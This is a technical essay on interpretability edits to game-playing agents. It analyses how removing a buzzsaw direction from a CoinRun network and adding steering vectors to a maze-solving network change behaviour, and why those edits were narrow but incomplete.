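The evidence is weaker for any single cause of death. Left-moving enemies killed the agent 16 times before the buzzsaw edit and 16 times after it, but the interval on the difference is about 11 deaths either way, so the true rate could have risen by two thirds. The group would have needed roughly 180,000 levels per agent for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of one quarter.

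Removing any direction from this layer may also have increased deaths by buzzsaw. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) rules out the corresponding objection for transformers, the type of network used in language models, by comparing the removal of a concept's direction with the removal of ten random directions. Removing the concept's direction reduced the separation between the concept and its contrast by 66.3 per cent on average, while removing random directions had only the tiny effect expected by chance. Hilton's group report no such control for CoinRun, but their two edits partly serve as controls for each other. Removing the enemy direction left deaths by buzzsaw at 36, against 37 originally, and removing the buzzsaw direction did not increase deaths by enemy, a pattern that general damage to the layer would not produce.

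### Enemies that turn round

The results of the left-moving enemy edit are less clear-cut. Deaths by buzzsaw and from other causes barely changed, from 45 combined to 43, but deaths by right-moving enemy rose from 12 to 97. That increase of 85 is eight times the noise, so the claim of no measurable effects can't be literally true of this edit unless deaths by right-moving enemy count as part of the edit's target.

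Hilton's group suggest as much in a brief note to their chart, where they point out that moving enemies can change direction. If the agent fails to react to an enemy approaching from the right, and the enemy turns round just before the collision, the tally records a death by right-moving enemy, although the agent died because it was blind to left-moving ones.

This explanation is plausible. The edit caused 538 extra deaths by enemy, and in 85 of them the enemy was moving right at the moment of collision. For the explanation to cover all 85, about one fatal enemy in six must have turned round after the point where the agent should have reacted, which is not unreasonable. The group had also found a separate direction for "agent or enemy moving right", which this edit did not target, and this supports the explanation.

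However, the same figures would appear if the removed direction carried some information about enemies in general. Enemies moving left and right are the same creature, and a network that receives one image at a time can only tell them apart by details such as the white trail. The channel might respond strongly to enemies moving left and weakly to enemies moving right. Removing it would then have a true side effect, making the agent slightly worse at dodging enemies moving right. We can't tell from the table which explanation is correct, because it records only the enemy's direction at the moment of death.

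Some fairly simple measurements could show whether the extra deaths come from enemies that turned. One could log the direction of each of the 97 fatal enemies over the 20 steps before the death, to see how many had recently turned. One could change the game so that enemies never turn, and count the deaths again. Or one could collect images in which the only enemy is moving right, run both networks on them, and compare the probabilities of the nine moves. If the probabilities are the same, the extra deaths come from enemies that turned.

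Even if turning accounts for all 85, the edit is narrow only in terms of the network's own categories. The network has a channel for enemies moving left, but in the game the same enemies also walk back to the right, so an agent that ignores them on the way left can't be kept safe from them on the way back. If the goal is an agent blind to all enemies, the extra deaths are desirable, and the edit falls short because it causes too few of them.

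### What a count of failures misses

These tests measure only whether the agent completes a level, so they don't detect changes in behaviour that still get the agent to the coin. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps for a level, depending on its difficulty, and the game allows 1,000. An edited agent could hesitate in front of every box, take three times as long over a typical level, and still complete every level.

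The training objective would reflect the difference, because it discounts rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step. A coin collected after 200 steps is worth 0.82 and one collected after 600 steps only 0.55, so the hesitant agent has lost a third of its discounted reward. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) argues that even comparing reward curves is not enough to understand how an agent behaves, and a count of failures is coarser than a reward curve. Time per level, jumps and near misses would all be easy to record.

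A closer comparison would have both agents play the same levels. *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a similar design to test what each part of a robot's memory does, removing one part at a time and comparing the reduced system with the full one on the same 800 episodes across 16 tasks. Tasks that don't use the missing part serve as controls. Removing the robot's memory of routes lowered its success rate by 90 percentage points on one task that depends on that memory. The largest change on a control task was a drop of 16 points. The robot never forms a route memory on that task, so differences of that size evidently occur for other reasons.

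CoinRun would allow an even stricter test. The agent draws its moves at random, but a researcher can give the original and edited agents the same levels and the same random numbers. If the edit removed only the agent's reaction to buzzsaws, both agents should then make exactly the same moves in any level without buzzsaws. Any different move would be a side effect, whether or not it led to a death, so comparing moves on a few hundred levels might reveal more than counting successes and failures on 10,000.

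A buzzsaw that kills the agent early in a level also prevents enemies further on from killing it. Medical statisticians call this a competing risk. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* gives the example of a patient who dies of cancer and so can no longer suffer the heart trouble that a trial is counting. An edit that causes many deaths by buzzsaw will therefore tend to lower the count of deaths by enemy, which could hide a real side effect.

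When Hilton's group made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, about a third of levels ended at one, and failures from all other causes fell from 36 to 15. The agent's network was unedited, so this fall probably happened because buzzsaw deaths ended levels before the agent could fail in other ways. Those levels may also have been the more dangerous ones, since CoinRun's difficulty setting controls both how often obstacles appear and how long the level is. The buzzsaw edit caused about 39 per cent as many extra buzzsaw deaths as invisibility did. If other failures fall in proportion to extra buzzsaw deaths, they should have dropped from 36 to about 28 with no change in the agent's other abilities, and they actually dropped to 29.

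The buzzsaw edit still passes after this correction, but by a smaller margin. The largest side effect the test could have missed rises from about 9 extra failures in 10,000 levels to perhaps 15.

Counting deaths per encounter instead of per level would remove most of the distortion in both the target effect and the side effects. A level can contain several buzzsaws, but the agent can die at only one of them. A failure rate of 12.76 per cent would mean that each buzzsaw killed the edited agent 12.76 per cent of the time if every level had one, but only about 4.5 per cent of the time if every level had three. The group published the weights of the edited networks, so other researchers can count deaths per encounter without repeating the edits.

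## Steering the maze agent while it runs

Hilton's group edited the CoinRun network once, before play began. Mini and colleagues instead changed the maze network's activations during play, without changing its weights. Before each move, their program changed some of the 32,768 activations in a layer about halfway through the network. The experimenter could switch the edit off between moves.

The team made three kinds of edit at this layer. One steers the mouse away from the cheese, another steers it towards the top-right corner, and the third sends it to a place the experimenter chooses. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, says they picked the layer by trying the first edit at every available layer and keeping the one where the results looked interesting. The edits would therefore probably work less well at a layer picked at random.

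### Subtracting the cheese

The first edit uses a steering vector, which is the difference between the network's activations for two images. Both images show the same maze with the mouse on its start square in the bottom-left corner, but only one of them contains cheese. If A stands for all the activations in the layer, the cheese vector is

*c* = A(cheese, mouse at start) − A(no cheese, mouse at start)

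The program calculates *c* once per maze. At every step it then replaces the activations for the current image with

A(current image) + α*c*

where the coefficient α sets the strength and direction of the edit. With α = −1, the program subtracts the vector. The team tried other strengths, but none made an appreciable difference.

On the start square, the subtraction is trivial. The activations with cheese, minus *c*, are exactly the activations without cheese, so the mouse behaves as if somebody had deleted the cheese from the image. But the mouse is itself part of the image, so the activations change as it moves, while *c* stays the same. Here is an invented example with two activations:

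| | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Start square, with cheese | 3 | 2 |
| Start square, without cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese vector | 2 | 2 |
| Later square, with cheese | 4 | 5 |
| Later square, with cheese, vector subtracted | 2 | 3 |
| Later square, without cheese | 2 | 0 |

The cheese adds 2 to the first activation wherever the mouse is, so subtracting 2 always removes its contribution. The second activation responds more strongly when the mouse is close to the cheese. For example, it might be 5 for cheese plus 3 for a nearby mouse minus 3, with negative totals set to zero. The cheese then raises it from 0 to 2 when the mouse is far away, but from 0 to 5 when the mouse is near. Subtracting 2 when the mouse is near leaves 3 instead of 0, so the later layers still receive some sign of the cheese.

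How often this matters depends on how far the mouse is from the cheese. In a convolutional network, information spreads across the image gradually, layer by layer. By this layer, a pixel in the top-left corner of the image can influence only 25 of the 256 positions in each channel, and a pixel in the middle about 100. The cheese vector is zero at the positions the cheese can't influence. If the cheese is so far from the start square and the mouse's current square that no position responds to both the cheese and one of those squares, subtracting the vector is still the same as deleting the cheese. The two can differ when the mouse comes close to the cheese, or when the maze is so small that everything is close. Mini and colleagues show mazes in which the edited mouse behaves just as it would without cheese, and one small maze in which it doesn't.

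A steering vector built by comparing outcomes can fail in a network without memory, as *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) shows. Such a vector would be the average activations from games where the mouse went to the cheese, minus the average from games where it went to the corner. At the fork between two routes, the network receives the same image whichever way the agent is about to go, so its activations are the same and their difference is zero. Any difference must come from later squares, and it reflects where the agent ended up, which may have no influence on the choice at the fork. In a small grid world with an upper and a lower route, a vector built from outcomes left the probability of taking the upper route at 0.41, against 0.43 without steering. The cheese vector avoids this problem because its two images differ only in what the experimenter wants to control.

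### What the mouse does at the fork

Mini and colleagues measured the effect in 100 mazes, using the move probabilities at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. Subtracting the cheese vector reduced the median probability of moving towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of moving towards the corner rose substantially, while that of doing anything else, such as standing still or turning back, hardly changed. The edit noticeably increased the probability of moving towards the cheese in only one maze, by 0.005.

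This target effect is very large, and it is easier to measure than the effects in CoinRun. Hilton's group had to count deaths, which depend partly on luck because the agent draws its moves at random. The maze probabilities come directly from the network's output, so only the selection of mazes involves chance, and 100 mazes are plenty for an effect this large.

The test is less informative about side effects because it covers only one square per maze. A mouse that correctly turned away from the cheese but then moved back and forth in the next corridor would still pass. The team also mapped the move probabilities at every square, and in the mazes shown, the edited mouse generally follows a sensible path to the right or top right. Nobody counted how many of the 100 edited mice reached a destination or measured how long they took.

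The team worried that any disturbance of this size might make the mouse ignore the cheese. To check, they took random numbers about as large as those in the cheese vector and added them to the layer's activations. This broke the policy. The map of move probabilities no longer showed a coherent path to the cheese, only short, scattered arrows. The orderly detour around the cheese must therefore depend on the vector's contents, not just its size.

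Random noise across the layer is a rough control because it also disturbs the activations that carry information about distant walls, while the cheese vector is zero far from the cheese. Noise confined to the positions where the cheese vector is nonzero would be a fairer comparison and might do much less damage. A cheese vector from another maze is a less disruptive control, and usually has no effect unless the cheese was in nearly the same place in both mazes.

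*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) compares a steering vector with random vectors at several strengths, in a model that navigates from images and verbal instructions. The model produced explicit reasoning in 12 per cent of cases, but in only 3 per cent when its surroundings looked unfamiliar. A steering vector built from the difference between two averages raised this to 20 per cent at a coefficient of 0.5, 55 per cent at 1, 90 per cent at 2 and 100 per cent at 4. Random vectors at the same coefficients never raised it above 3 per cent. In the maze, by contrast, the noise destroyed behaviour that was already there.

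Mini and colleagues also tried adding the cheese vector, which made practically no difference across the 100 mazes. They had thought the vector might represent a general tendency to seek cheese, in which case adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more.

### A vector that points to the corner

Turner had looked for other steering vectors in the maze network and found none. Then an observation by his colleague Peli Grietzer, who had found channel 55, suggested a new one. The mouse tends towards the top right but often stops short of the corner, for example in a dead end below it. Grietzer noticed that the mouse went to the top right more readily when the highest square it could reach there was closer to the corner of the whole image.

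Turner therefore took a maze and made a second version with an extra corridor leading to the extreme top-right corner. The mouse was on its start square in both versions, and the cheese stayed where it was. The top-right vector is

*t* = A(maze with added path, mouse at start) − A(original maze, mouse at start)

The program then adds *t* to the activations at every step while the mouse walks through the original maze, which has no such corridor. The maze used to calculate the vector must contain a real path. In Turner's experience, an isolated empty square in the corner, walled on all sides, is not enough.

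Turner had given the idea a 30 per cent chance of working at the first attempt, and it did. In a maze where the mouse normally settled in a dead end on the right-hand side, adding the vector sent it to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues then tested the vector on the decision squares of 100 mazes, where it strongly increased the probability of the move towards the corner. The vector usually had less effect in small mazes, and in one 3 by 3 maze it had none.

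The cheese and top-right vectors are the successes from a larger set of attempts, so they don't show that one can build a working vector for every behaviour.

Turner also varied the coefficient. These are the effects in a single maze, the one with the dead end:

| Coefficient | Effect on the mouse |
|---|---|
| −1 | Practically none |
| 0.5 | Slight |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the corner, mostly from squares in the upper right |
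| 5 | Goes up instead of down in the right-most column |
| 10 | More likely to go up in the right-most column, little change elsewhere |
| 20 | Much more likely to go down or left from every square |

The mouse still behaves reasonably when the edit is ten times the size of the difference between the two images. This surprised Turner, since nothing in training prepared the network for such activations. At twenty times, the mouse no longer behaves reasonably and even tends to move away from the corner.

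Experiments on robots show a similar rise and fall, measured in success rates. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the shift that reinforcement learning produced in a robot policy's activations, scales it by a coefficient, and adds it to the policy as it was before that training. On one group of tasks, the success rate rose from 82.8 to 88.2 per cent at a coefficient of 0.5 but fell to 73.2 per cent at 2. On another group, it was still rising at 2, where it reached 98.8 per cent, up from 95.4. A coefficient that helps on one set of tasks can therefore hurt on another, and one tuned on a single maze may likewise not suit other mazes.

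The two maze vectors can also work together. When the program subtracts the cheese vector and adds the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the extreme top-right corner. The evidence is a set of illustrated examples, and Mini and colleagues say only that the vectors "sometimes" don't interfere with each other, which surprised them.

The cheese vector is zero far from the cheese, and the top-right vector is likewise zero far from the added corridor. If the cheese is at the bottom left of a large maze, the two edits change almost entirely different activations, so they can hardly interfere with each other at this layer. They could still interfere in later layers, which combine information from the whole image. Cheese near the top-right corner would be a harder test because the vectors would overlap.

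### Why each vector works in only one direction

Subtracting the cheese vector makes the mouse less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it doesn't make the mouse more likely to. Adding the top-right vector makes the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it doesn't make the mouse less likely to. Turner finds this puzzling and doesn't explain it. If the later layers responded in proportion to the activations, subtracting a vector would have the opposite effect to adding it.

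One possible explanation is that steering works when it moves the activations towards those for an image the network could receive. In a maze with cheese, subtracting the cheese vector works, and it moves the activations towards those for a maze without cheese, which is an ordinary image. Adding the vector fails, and it moves them towards those for a maze with twice as much cheese in the same place, which the network has never received. Likewise, in a maze without the extra corridor, adding the top-right vector works, and it moves the activations towards those for a maze that has one. Subtracting it fails, perhaps because there is no corridor to remove.

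The later layers could easily behave like this. Suppose that they use a cheese signal *s* only up to a ceiling of 1, and that *s* is 1 when there is cheese. They use a corridor signal *r* only if it is above a floor of 0, and *r* is 0 when there is no corridor. Each vector has a size of 1:

| | Signal before the edit | Used after adding 1 | Used after subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese, min(*s*, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
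| Corridor, max(*r*, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding 1 to the cheese signal raises it from 1 to 2, but the later layers still use only 1. Subtracting 1 from the corridor signal lowers it from 0 to −1, but the later layers still treat it as 0. This toy network reproduces all four results.

Two easy experiments would test this explanation. Adding the cheese vector in a maze whose cheese has been removed should make the mouse head for where the cheese was. Subtracting the top-right vector in a maze that really has the extra corridor should make the mouse less likely to go to the corner. A null result in either test would be strong evidence against the explanation.

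There are already some reasons to doubt the ceiling explanation. In the network that Langosco's group trained with a 6 by 6 cheese region instead of 5 by 5, adding the cheese vector did make the mouse seek cheese more, at least in the one maze that Turner reports. A ceiling would therefore have to be lower in the 5 by 5 network than in this closely related one. The unedited mouse also fails to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of mazes with a decision square, so it isn't already seeking the cheese as much as it could. If there is a ceiling, it limits how strongly the network registers the cheese, and other factors determine whether the mouse goes there.

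Steering vectors are also unreliable in language models, and research there offers more general explanations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a fixed shift may be too crude an approximation of how a model represents a feature, and that the strength required may vary from one input to the next. It also hypothesizes that a large shift produces activations unlike any the model normally has, and that it disturbs unrelated features. These two hypotheses could explain the breakdown at a coefficient of 20. They explain the one-way effects less well, because an edit that disturbed the network should have some effect, and these edits do practically nothing.

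Poupart and colleagues steered their grid-world agent both ways by adding a fixed vector, so the one-way effects aren't inherent in that method either. For each recorded move, they calculated the change in activations that would make the move more probable, and weighted it by how well the game met the standard they wanted to impose. They averaged these weighted changes to get the steering vector. Steering toward the upper route raised its probability from 0.43 to 0.82, and steering toward the lower route raised its probability from 0.57 to 0.83. They derived their vector from the agent's choices, whereas the maze vectors come from differences between images, and an image can only lack cheese or contain it.

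### Sending the mouse somewhere else

Both vectors change thousands of activations and steer the mouse towards or away from a fixed target. The third edit changes a single activation and lets the experimenter choose the destination. It uses channel 55, one of the 11 channels that track the cheese's location. Its activations are normally about 0.6 where the cheese is and about −0.2 elsewhere. Mini and colleagues overwrite one of them with +5.5 and run the rest of the network as usual. The mouse then often heads for the corresponding part of the maze and ignores the real cheese.

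The program chooses which activation to overwrite by scaling the target's position in the maze down to the size of the channel. The game grid has 25 by 25 squares and the channel has 16 by 16 positions, so a target in column 20 maps to 20 × 16/25 = 12.8, or roughly the channel's 13th column. Each activation covers about one and a half squares in each direction, so the edit can indicate a neighbourhood in the maze but not an exact square.

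The value of 5.5 is about nine times what real cheese produces. The team chose it by hand in a single maze because it worked better than lower values. This complicates the idea of a ceiling on the cheese signal, since a stronger signal in channel 55 evidently still has more effect. However, the other ten cheese-following channels still indicate the real cheese's location or no location, and the extra strength may be needed to outweigh them.

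Replacing the whole channel, with −0.2 everywhere except at the target, works about as well as changing one activation. It also makes the mouse slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the channel no longer marks it. This suggests that the effect comes mostly from the positive value and that the pattern of negative values around it matters little. The same edit in channel 88 has a similar effect, but in channel 42 it influences the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

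Retargeting often fails. It works fairly reliably for targets in the upper right of the maze but much less reliably for targets in the lower part, and in some mazes it almost never works. The mouse sometimes ignores the edited location, just as the unedited mouse sometimes ignores the cheese.

### Measuring how well retargeting works

To compare targets at different distances, Mini and colleagues use the normalized path probability. If the mouse takes the correct moves along the only direct route from the start to a target with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the score is their geometric mean:

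normalized path probability = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a target is three steps away and the probabilities of the correct moves are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Their product, 0.216, is the chance that the mouse reaches the target without a wrong move or pause. The score is the cube root of that product, 0.6. A mouse that made each correct move with probability 0.6 would have the same chance of reaching the target this way.

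Taking the root makes short and long routes comparable, but it also makes the score much higher than the chance of completing the route. With channel 55 edited, the average score over all the squares of 13 by 13 mazes was 0.647, and editing all 11 channels raised it slightly. The table shows what such scores mean for routes of different lengths.

| Score | Direct route of 3 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
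|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.647 | 27% | 1.3% | 0.02% |

The top-right corner of a 13 by 13 maze is at least 24 steps from the start, so a 20-step route is not unusual. At a score of 0.647, the mouse would walk a 20-step route without a detour about once in 6,000 attempts.

That figure underestimates how often the mouse arrives, because a mouse can pause or turn back and still get there. A mouse that moves forward with probability 0.6 at each of 20 steps, and otherwise stands still, scores only 0.6 but always arrives, after about 33 moves on average. A mouse that always moves forward in corridors but takes the correct turning at one crucial fork only once in 100 times scores 0.79 (the 20th root of 0.01), even though it is worse at reaching the target. Counting how many mice reach the target within a fixed number of moves would avoid this problem.

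Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the mazes for these measurements to reduce variance. The scores therefore measure how well the edit attracts the mouse when there is no cheese. The evidence for how often the edit draws the mouse away from real cheese consists of example mazes.

The mouse is easier to retarget to squares near the route from the start to the top-right corner, which it tends to follow anyway. For every square in 100 mazes, the team measured its distance in steps from this route and how well they could retarget the mouse to it. They used a stronger version of the edit, which writes +2.3 into seven of the cheese-following channels. The average retargeting score was about 0.9 on the route, fell below 0.3 at 25 steps away, and levelled off at around 0.2 beyond that. The averages are less certain at greater distances because only large mazes have squares that far from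 the route.

A mouse that picked one of its five moves at random would score 0.2 for every square. At 25 steps or more from the route to the corner, the edited mouse does hardly better than chance. The edit still has some effect there, since it raised the average score at every distance. The unedited mouse does worse than chance at reaching such places because it is heading somewhere else. Close to the route, the edit multiplied the score by up to about five.

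High scores for targets on the route are weak evidence that the edit works, because the unedited mouse would go that way too. Even when the target is some way off the route, the first part of the journey usually runs along it, and these easy steps raise the average. The edit has to make the mouse leave the route at the right square, but the score gives that move no more weight than any step along a corridor.

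Maze size also affects the result. Turner had the impression that the mouse was harder to retarget in small mazes, but later measurements show that the average score falls as mazes get larger. Both can be true, because every square in a small maze is close to the route, so the score is high with or without the edit and the edit can change little. In a large maze the edit can make a more visible difference, but there are also many remote squares that the mouse can hardly be sent to.

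## Why the edits were incomplete

An edit can be narrow without being complete, since an edit that did nothing would have no side effects. The CoinRun edit meant to blind the agent to buzzsaws caused no detectable rise in deaths from other hazards, but the agent still avoided many buzzsaws.

### How far the edits went

To find out what real blindness would look like, Hilton's group made the buzzsaws completely invisible but still deadly, and ran the unedited agent on 10,000 levels. Buzzsaws killed it in 32.20 per cent of them. With visible buzzsaws, the figure was 0.37 per cent for the unedited agent and 12.76 per cent for the edited one, so

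completeness = (12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 12.39 / 31.83 ≈ 39%

Counting by level instead of by encounter makes the edit look slightly more complete. If every level had three equally dangerous buzzsaws, the edit would be only 36 per cent complete when measured by encounter.

Hilton's group also tried repeating the edit, presumably by finding another buzzsaw direction in the edited network and removing that as well. They could not get past about 50 per cent by the same measure without affecting the agent's other abilities. At 50 per cent, buzzsaws would kill the agent in roughly 16 per cent of levels. The group describe this as a brief experiment and don't say which abilities suffered or how badly, so 50 per cent is only a rough limit. They published no run with invisible enemies, so the completeness of the enemy edit is unknown.

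Putting real cheese on the target square is the maze equivalent of making the buzzsaw invisible. Mini and colleagues compared this with their retargeting edits, using the average probability of a correct move along the direct route. Over all the squares of 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven cheese-tracking channels. That gain doubles the chance of walking straight to a target ten steps away, from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, but the team show that result only as a coloured map of one maze, so readers cannot calculate how complete the edits were as a percentage.

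A stronger edit to one channel doesn't make up for leaving out the others. In a web summary of the maze paper, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) report that writing 1.0 into all eleven channels worked best, followed by writing 2.3 into seven of them, then writing 5.5 into channel 55. The seven-channel edit adds up to 16.1 and the eleven-channel edit to 11, so the number of channels seems to matter more than the total strength.

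A 2023 follow-up on the same network found something similar much later in the network, in the last convolutional layer. The researcher compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, which made the route to the cheese start upwards in one and to the right in the other. Setting the 16 channels that seemed most important for this difference to zero changed the move probabilities a lot, but the mouse still went to the cheese rather than the corner. The researcher considers this a poor test because some important channels are never near zero in normal play (one ranges from about 20 to 55). It is also only one illustration, but zeroing those 16 channels was evidently not enough to remove the network's information about the way to the cheese.

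### The argument for redundancy

Hilton's group conclude that their network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, and Mini's group conclude that theirs has further cheese-seeking mechanisms they didn't find. For CoinRun, the argument has five steps:

1. The edit removes the entire response along the buzzsaw direction, at every position in every image. This follows from the algebra of the projection.
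2. The later layers receive no information about the image except through layer 2b, because the network has no residual connections.
3. Visible buzzsaws still killed the edited agent far less often than invisible ones killed the unedited agent.
4. Other directions in layer 2b must therefore carry information about buzzsaws, and the later layers must use it to choose moves.
5. Removing more of this information damages other abilities, so it probably shares directions with information about other things.

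The move from step 3 to step 4 has a gap because it compares two different networks. If the edit had made the agent jump more often, the agent would clear some buzzsaws without detecting them. Running the edited agent with invisible buzzsaws would show whether this happened, but Hilton's group report no such run. The gap is probably small, because the two networks produce identical outputs whenever nothing activates the removed direction. If only buzzsaws activate it, the two agents must behave identically when the buzzsaws are invisible, and any advantage the edited agent has with visible ones must come from detecting them. Step 5 is weaker because it rests entirely on the brief experiment with repeated edits.

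In the maze, the retargeting edit had less effect than real cheese, but this does not by itself show that other channels also track the cheese. The edit could also fall short because it is a crude imitation of what cheese does to the eleven known channels. Real cheese in the middle of the image can affect about 100 positions in each channel, while the edit changes only one. To separate these explanations, one could copy all eleven channels in full from a maze with cheese on the target square and recalculate the score. If it were still lower than the score for real cheese, the rest of the effect would have to come from the other 117 channels.

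The experiments that removed cheese information are better evidence for redundancy. Zeroing channel 55 had only a slight effect, whereas subtracting the cheese vector, which can change all 128 channels, had a very large effect.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains why removing one part at a time can mislead. If two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would break it, the bottle still breaks when one child is stopped, so someone who tested the rocks one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Mueller therefore recommends also writing a high activation where there is normally none. Retargeting channel 55, for example, reveals an influence that zeroing it mostly hides.

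Mueller also points out that causes in neural networks usually add up rather than completely duplicate each other, so each has some measurable effect on its own. The buzzsaw direction seems to be partially redundant in this way, since removing it alone had a large effect.

### Two detectors for one object

A hypothetical example shows how partial redundancy can produce both a narrow first edit and a ceiling. Suppose a network has a "blade" channel that detects 95 per cent of buzzsaws and an "edge" channel that detects 60 per cent of them and also responds to platform edges. The agent dodges a buzzsaw if either channel detects it, and the channels fail independently. The unedited agent then fails to detect 0.05 × 0.40 = 2 per cent of buzzsaws.

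| Channels removed | Buzzsaws missed | Completeness | Platform edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% | intact |
| Blade | 40% | 39% | intact |
| Edge | 5% | 3% | lost |
| Both | 100% | 100% | lost |

Removing the blade channel is a narrow edit with a large target effect, but it is only 39 per cent complete. I chose the detection rates to match the CoinRun figure, so the match is not evidence that the real network works this way. Removing the edge channel alone adds only 3 percentage points to the misses, so a researcher testing channels one by one might conclude that it played no part in detecting buzzsaws. Removing both channels adds 98 points, far more than the 41-point sum of their separate effects.

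Blinding this agent completely requires removing the edge channel, which also removes the agent's information about platform edges. An editor could instead weaken the channel, which would blind the agent somewhat more but also do some damage to platform detection. The limit on blinding would then depend on how much damage the editor was willing to accept. Hilton's group may have reached this limit at 50 per cent.

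*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) uses a test that could detect this kind of redundancy. The test removes a component from the full network, and then from a stripped-down version that keeps only the components identified as active. If the stripped-down version lacks a hidden duplicate of the component, the removal does more harm there than in the full network. In the example, removing the blade channel adds 38 points to the misses when the edge channel is present and 95 points when it is absent. The same comparison should be possible in CoinRun, with layer 2b reduced to the directions researchers have identified.

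Redundancy can also extend across layers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a language model that navigates a grid. Information about the state of the grid can be read from the model's activations, but narrow edits to single layers don't easily steer the model. The paper takes this as a sign that the information is distributed across layers. That can't explain the incomplete edits in CoinRun, because all the information there has to pass through layer 2b.

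### A single feature, badly aimed at

An incomplete edit doesn't prove that the network has two buzzsaw detectors. It might have only one, and the researchers might have removed a slightly wrong direction. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove that a concept with only one underlying dimension can require two removals, depending on how the network mixes it with other information.

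Their construction is easy to translate into game terms. Let *s* be the strength of a buzzsaw signal and *p* the strength of a platform signal, and suppose that the network stores them in two channels:

- channel 1 = *s* + *p*
- channel 2 = *p*

Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 gives exactly *s*, so (1, −1) is the ideal direction for reading off the buzzsaw signal, but it is the wrong direction to remove. Projecting it out replaces both channels with their average, *s*/2 + *p*, which still contains half the buzzsaw signal. A second projection could remove the rest only by setting both channels to zero, which would also remove the platform signal. Projecting out (1, 0) instead removes the whole buzzsaw signal in one edit by setting channel 1 to zero, and it leaves *p* intact in channel 2.

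The badly aimed edit produces the same results as redundancy, because the first removal is incomplete and the second does damage. In a simulation, Jin and colleagues repeatedly removed directions that predicted an angle, until a new predictor failed. When they kept information about the angle separate from unrelated information, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. When they mixed the two, as in the example above, it took 5.75 rounds on average, although the angle was no more complicated than before.

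Hilton's group found their directions by factorizing attributions, which isn't designed to find the direction whose removal would most completely erase a feature. Their buzzsaw direction could well be slightly off. One could check by recording layer 2b's activations on many images of buzzsaws. If the remaining channels always respond in fixed proportion to the buzzsaw channel, there is only one feature, and a corrected direction would capture it. If they respond to buzzsaws that the buzzsaw channel misses, the network has at least partly independent detectors.

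The edits might also have been the wrong size. This is hard to argue for CoinRun, where zero was probably a reasonable replacement value. In the maze, the team tuned the strengths by hand, so better values may exist. But a lack of strength in channel 55 can't be the problem, because both the one-channel and eleven-channel edits exceed the roughly 0.6 that real cheese produces there, and real cheese still attracts the mouse more effectively. The proportions between channels could be wrong, since the eleven-channel edit writes 1.0 into every channel regardless of what real cheese would produce there.

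### Could a better method raise the ceiling?

A similar problem arises in language and image models when researchers try to remove one concept from a network's activations while keeping another. The damage to the second concept depends on the angle between the directions that represent the two concepts. Let ρ be the cosine of that angle, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 or −1 for directions along the same line. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows that removing one direction by orthogonal projection leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other's squared strength. This is 64 per cent at ρ = 0.6 and only 19 per cent at ρ = 0.9.

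In the extreme case, two features point in exactly opposite directions. In tests on 30 small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and contain such a pair, A and B, removing B's direction reduced the detection of B to chance but also more than doubled the error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046.

If the directions are not parallel, an oblique projection can remove B and leave A unchanged. But it must amplify some other activation patterns by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99. Hilton's group used an orthogonal projection, so a better projection might have got them past 50 per cent, provided the remaining buzzsaw information didn't overlap too closely with something the agent needed.

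The method most like their repeated edit is iterative nullspace projection. As Holstege and colleagues describe it, it trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until a linear classifier can no longer predict the concept. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) compared it with newer methods in 39 tests on language models. After each removal, they trained a new, non-linear classifier to recover the concept, and limited how much accuracy a control concept could lose.

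| Permitted loss on the control concept | Iterative nullspace projection | Best new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 14.1 points above chance | 1.6 points above chance |
| 10 points | 13.6 points above chance | 0.0 points above chance |

(Each average leaves out the few tests in which a method exceeded the permitted loss.)

Permitting ten times as much damage hardly helped the older method, because linear projections leave behind information that a non-linear classifier can still use. The later layers of a game-playing network are also non-linear, so the method, rather than the network, may account for some of the limit on the CoinRun edits. The new method takes small steps and keeps the edited activations close to those that real inputs produce. Even this method, the best of them, does more damage when concepts overlap. Gender is closely tied to profession in the test data, and the method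 reduced gender prediction to chance in only 3 of 13 models when the permitted loss was 1 point, but in 12 of 13 when it was 5 points.

These results don't carry over directly to CoinRun. Avitan and colleagues measured what a new classifier could recover, whereas Hilton's group measured what the agent did, and a network may not use everything a classifier can find. Hilton's group could also build their projection into the next layer's weights with a single multiplication. That isn't possible with the new method, because it calculates a separate change for each set of activations.

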